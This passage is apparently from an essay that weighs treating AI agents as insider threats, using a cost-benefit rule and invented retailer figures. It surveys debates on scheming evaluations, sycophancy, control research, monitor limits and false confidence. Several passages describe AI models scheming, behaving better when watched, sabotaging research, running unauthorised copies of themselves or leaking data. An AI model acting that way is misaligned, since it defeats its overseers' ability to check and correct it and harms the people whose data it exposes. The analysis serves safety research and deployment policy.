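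The deployer may also ignore losses to other people. Suppose only $100 million of the $1 billion would fall on the deployer, and the rest on its customers and on strangers. If it counts only its own share, and *M* is zero, it will refuse the safeguard unless *p* is above 4 percent, ten times the break-even value for everyone together. The customers can't correct this because they don't know what the agent has access to. A law that made the deployer pay for the whole loss would correct it, provided the deployer had enough money to pay.

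### A tool without intent

Some people reject the insider assumption because they think it misdescribes software. One reader replied to *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that AI is just the next step in automation after scripts and macros, and has no intent. Another reply was that a properly aligned AI is easier to control than a person, since it won't plug in a USB stick it found in the car park.

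Some researchers have related doubts about the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking a strong theoretical framework. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that several researchers whose work was criticised thought the criticism too sweeping. Greenblatt, for example, felt "lumped in" with weaker work, although the institute had credited a 2024 study he led with a strong control condition.

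*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for one of the usual signs of scheming, that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The paper suggests that models may be acting out what they think AI researchers want to see. Its first piece of evidence is that models told they were serving real users still classified 15 to 55 percent of the interactions as evaluations. A scheming model that suspected a test should behave well, but models told this still misbehave.

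Baek and colleagues also examined one model's internal activity as it processed examples of this behaviour. Features associated with how an answer would be rated were 75 percent more active in the monitored examples than in the unmonitored ones. Features associated with getting caught were strongly active in both, and only 7 percent more active in the monitored examples. The researchers conclude that current methods cannot distinguish scheming from sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. They acknowledge that a sophisticated scheming model might misbehave during a suspected test if it treated the signs of a test as unreliable.

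The retailer's loss is the same whether an agent leaks the database to pursue a secret aim or because it has slipped into playing a villain. But the explanation affects which safeguards will work. A scheming model might wait for a good opportunity to misbehave, while a model playing a part has no reason to wait, so spot checks should give a fair picture of it. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose a lower *p*, though not zero, and it doesn't affect *M*.

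### Mistakes as the larger problem

Another reply to Shlegeris's post pointed out that accidents are by far the most common cause of damage by insiders. Google's review of its coding agents supports this.

This is a strong argument that a deployer with a small budget should first buy the safeguards that prevent mistakes and compromise, which the rule already favours through *M*. But the most frequent cause of harm may not cause the largest loss. In the retailer's invented figures, mistakes are twenty times as likely as compromise but cause a fifth as much expected loss.

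*M* also needn't fall just because the agent becomes more reliable. *Claude Mythos The System Card*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, observes that the model makes fewer of the usual mistakes than its predecessors but will probably get more responsibility, which makes each remaining mistake more serious.

### Models too capable to contain

Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that their approach won't work for arbitrarily powerful AI, and they are most worried about superhuman skill at hacking and persuasion. The approach relies on people and weaker, trusted models to check a stronger model's work. If the stronger model becomes too much more capable than its checkers, they can no longer tell what its actions will do.

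Their case therefore depends on timing. They expect models that can greatly speed up safety research to arrive before models that nobody can contain, and they want to use the earlier models to prepare for the later ones. The gap between the two could be less than a year if a developer builds stronger models as fast as it can.

They also argue that developers would gain less by rushing than they might think. Suppose the safeguards take three months to set up, and the remaining safety research would take people 30 years. An AI that makes the research 30 times faster finishes it in a year, so the whole project takes 15 months. An AI that makes it 3,000 times faster finishes it in less than four days, but the project still takes just over three months because of the setup. The second AI does the research a hundred times faster than the first but completes the project only about five times faster,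 and it may be much more dangerous.

In the decision rule, *r* is smaller for a much more capable model. If a monitor would stop only one in a thousand hostile acts, then with *L* at $1 billion it prevents at most $1 million in losses a year, and no value of *p* can justify spending $2 million on it for that purpose. In that case the deployer should stop relying on the monitor and withhold access, or not use the model, rather than relax.

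### False confidence

A safeguard can also do harm by working well enough to reassure people. Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025) that society takes a danger seriously after moderately bad accidents. Deaths led to improvements in aviation safety, even where engineers already knew about the faults. If AI companies stop moderate incidents internally, the public will hear only that the safety systems worked as designed, and the first failure it notices may be one that nobody can recover from. Kulveit compares this to a dam that holds back ordinary floods. People feel safe and build houses near the river, and then the largest flood bursts the dam.

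One critic replied that the public would never see most of the dangerous things a scheming model might do inside a company, such as sabotaging research or running unauthorised copies of itself. In those cases, if the company doesn't catch the model, nobody will. Another objected that Kulveit's reasoning amounts to letting today's houses flood because of what people might build later.

The events of 2026 partly support Kulveit's view of public incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. But the incidents Anthropic then found became a warning only because it searched its records and published the result. Nadella's principle of incident disclosure would therefore address much of Kulveit's worry, if companies followed it even when the details were embarrassing.

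False confidence can also affect a single deployer. If a monitor prevents half of the expected loss, but the company trusts it enough to triple the damage the agent could do, the expected loss ends up 50 percent higher than before. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a general version of this argument in *AI Safety*. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On those assumptions, safety work makes things worse. The third assumption is plausible for monitors, which make people more willing to give an agent more to do. It is much less plausible for narrow permissions, which reduce the power the agent has when it fails.

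### Wentworth's case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that control addresses the wrong danger. In his simplified account, developers first build AI roughly as capable as people and later build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks most of the risk to humanity comes from superintelligence. Advocates of control hope the earlier AI will work out how to make superintelligence safe.

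Wentworth expects early AI to produce "slop", meaning research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can check the research by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens, so the developer accepts a false solution and goes ahead. This can happen without the AI scheming, and safeguards against scheming would not prevent it. Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the total risk comes from other sources.

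Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of the limits of control, but not a convincing argument for giving control less than about 20 percent of all safety research. He thought preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research was valuable under almost any assumptions, and he counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of the problem. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix compared with other problems, which neither had argued through.

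A reader applied invented numbers to the dispute. In this hypothetical, humanity has to survive early AI and then superintelligence, and $1 billion can go to either control or alignment.

| Spending | Chance of surviving early AI | Chance of surviving superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

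The reader concluded that both were worth funding and that the model was therefore not an argument against control. But with the same numbers, alignment raises the chance of survival 18 times as much as control does, which supports Wentworth if the two compete for the same researchers. Someone who thought the two stages were about equally dangerous would get a much more even split between alignment and control.

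This concerns how to divide research effort, and it has little bearing on most deployers. The retailer doesn't draw anyone away from alignment research by issuing a narrower credential. Wentworth's slop is a more immediate concern for the retailer, because an agent can write a persuasive but wrong sales forecast, and limiting its permissions won't catch the error.

### Everywhere, by access, or by record

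A deployer that accepts the decision rule still needs a policy, because it can't do a separate calculation for every action. It could apply the insider assumption to every agent, base it on what each agent can access and whether any damage it could do is reversible, or apply it strictly at first and relax it as a model builds a good record.

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $100,000 a year for each agent, halves the loss from hostile acts, and has no other benefit (all figures are invented). The probability of a hostile act at which the safeguards break even then depends only on the agent's access.

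| Agent's job | Loss from a hostile act | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Writing product descriptions | $20,000 | Above 100%, so never worthwhile |
| Repairing the checkout page | $2 million | 10% |
| Managing the customer database and its backups | $200 million | 0.1% |

Treating all three alike would waste money on the first agent and use up employees' patience with security, which the company needs for the third. But a uniform policy doesn't depend on anyone classifying agents correctly. If an engineer lets the agent that writes product descriptions exchange messages with the one that manages the database, the writing agent's $20,000 rating becomes badly wrong, and people may not think to update it.

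The two policies combine fairly easily. Every agent can have simple safeguards, such as a separate identity, a log and a way to shut it down, while more demanding ones, such as human review, can be reserved for cases where the possible loss is large. Company statements differ in emphasis. Rowe (2026), in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*, reports that a Google roadmap from June 2026 describes AI agents in general as potential insider threats. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November to treat "some of these models" as insider risks, while also wanting every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely adds that a bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions.

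Whether damage can be undone often depends more on the action than on the agent. If the retailer keeps backups that the agent can't access, it can restore a deleted customer database in an afternoon, but it can't undo sending a copy to a stranger. The retailer could therefore let the agent delete records and review the deletions later, but require approval before the agent sends any records outside the company.

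### Whether good conduct can earn trust

Relaxing safeguards as a model builds a record of good behaviour reduces *C*. Google DeepMind plans something similar, widening an agent's permissions as it verifies the agent's behaviour, and employers do the same with new staff. But a scheming model would also behave well while it waited for a better opportunity.

A good record is reasonable evidence of how often an agent makes mistakes. If it completes 10,000 tasks without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes on similar work is probably below about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. An agent doesn't choose when to make an honest mistake, so its past work is a fair sample, and the retailer can safely lower its estimate of *M*.

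The length of a model's clean record matters much less than whether a hostile model would have acted differently during that time. Suppose there is a 20 percent suspicion that a model is scheming, and it then has a clean year. If every scheming model would also have had a clean year, the suspicion stays at 20 percent. If half of them would have slipped up and someone would have noticed, it falls to 11 percent. An agent that has never been able to open the customer database has had no chance to steal it, so its clean record is weak evidence about what it would do with access.

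Tom Davidson is more optimistic. Replying to an argument that weak scheming models might simply behave well, he suggests that developers could then have them do a lot of work on better tests, which could catch the next generation. A later model would have to be much cleverer to defeat, on its first attempt, a test that an earlier model had spent a long time designing. This could work even if the earlier model's good behaviour was insincere, as long as its work was good. But a model can behave perfectly and still write a poor test, either on purpose or because, as Wentworth fears, its work is slop that nobody can recognise as slop.

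A developer can also offer evidence other than the model's past behaviour. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build a structured argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Evidence that a model lacks the ability to scheme would be stronger than a long record of good behaviour, but it stops applying when a more capable version arrives.

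Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after the initial tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore recommends relying less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorization, under which permission to operate has to be renewed. At the retailer, any wider access could lapse after three months, or as soon as the model changes, unless somebody reviews the incidents and renews the access.

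If the agent has performed well for a year, the retailer might let it update product pages without approval, since staff can restore the old version in a minute if something goes wrong. That record is a much weaker reason to give the agent access to the customer database, because the retailer could never get leaked addresses back.
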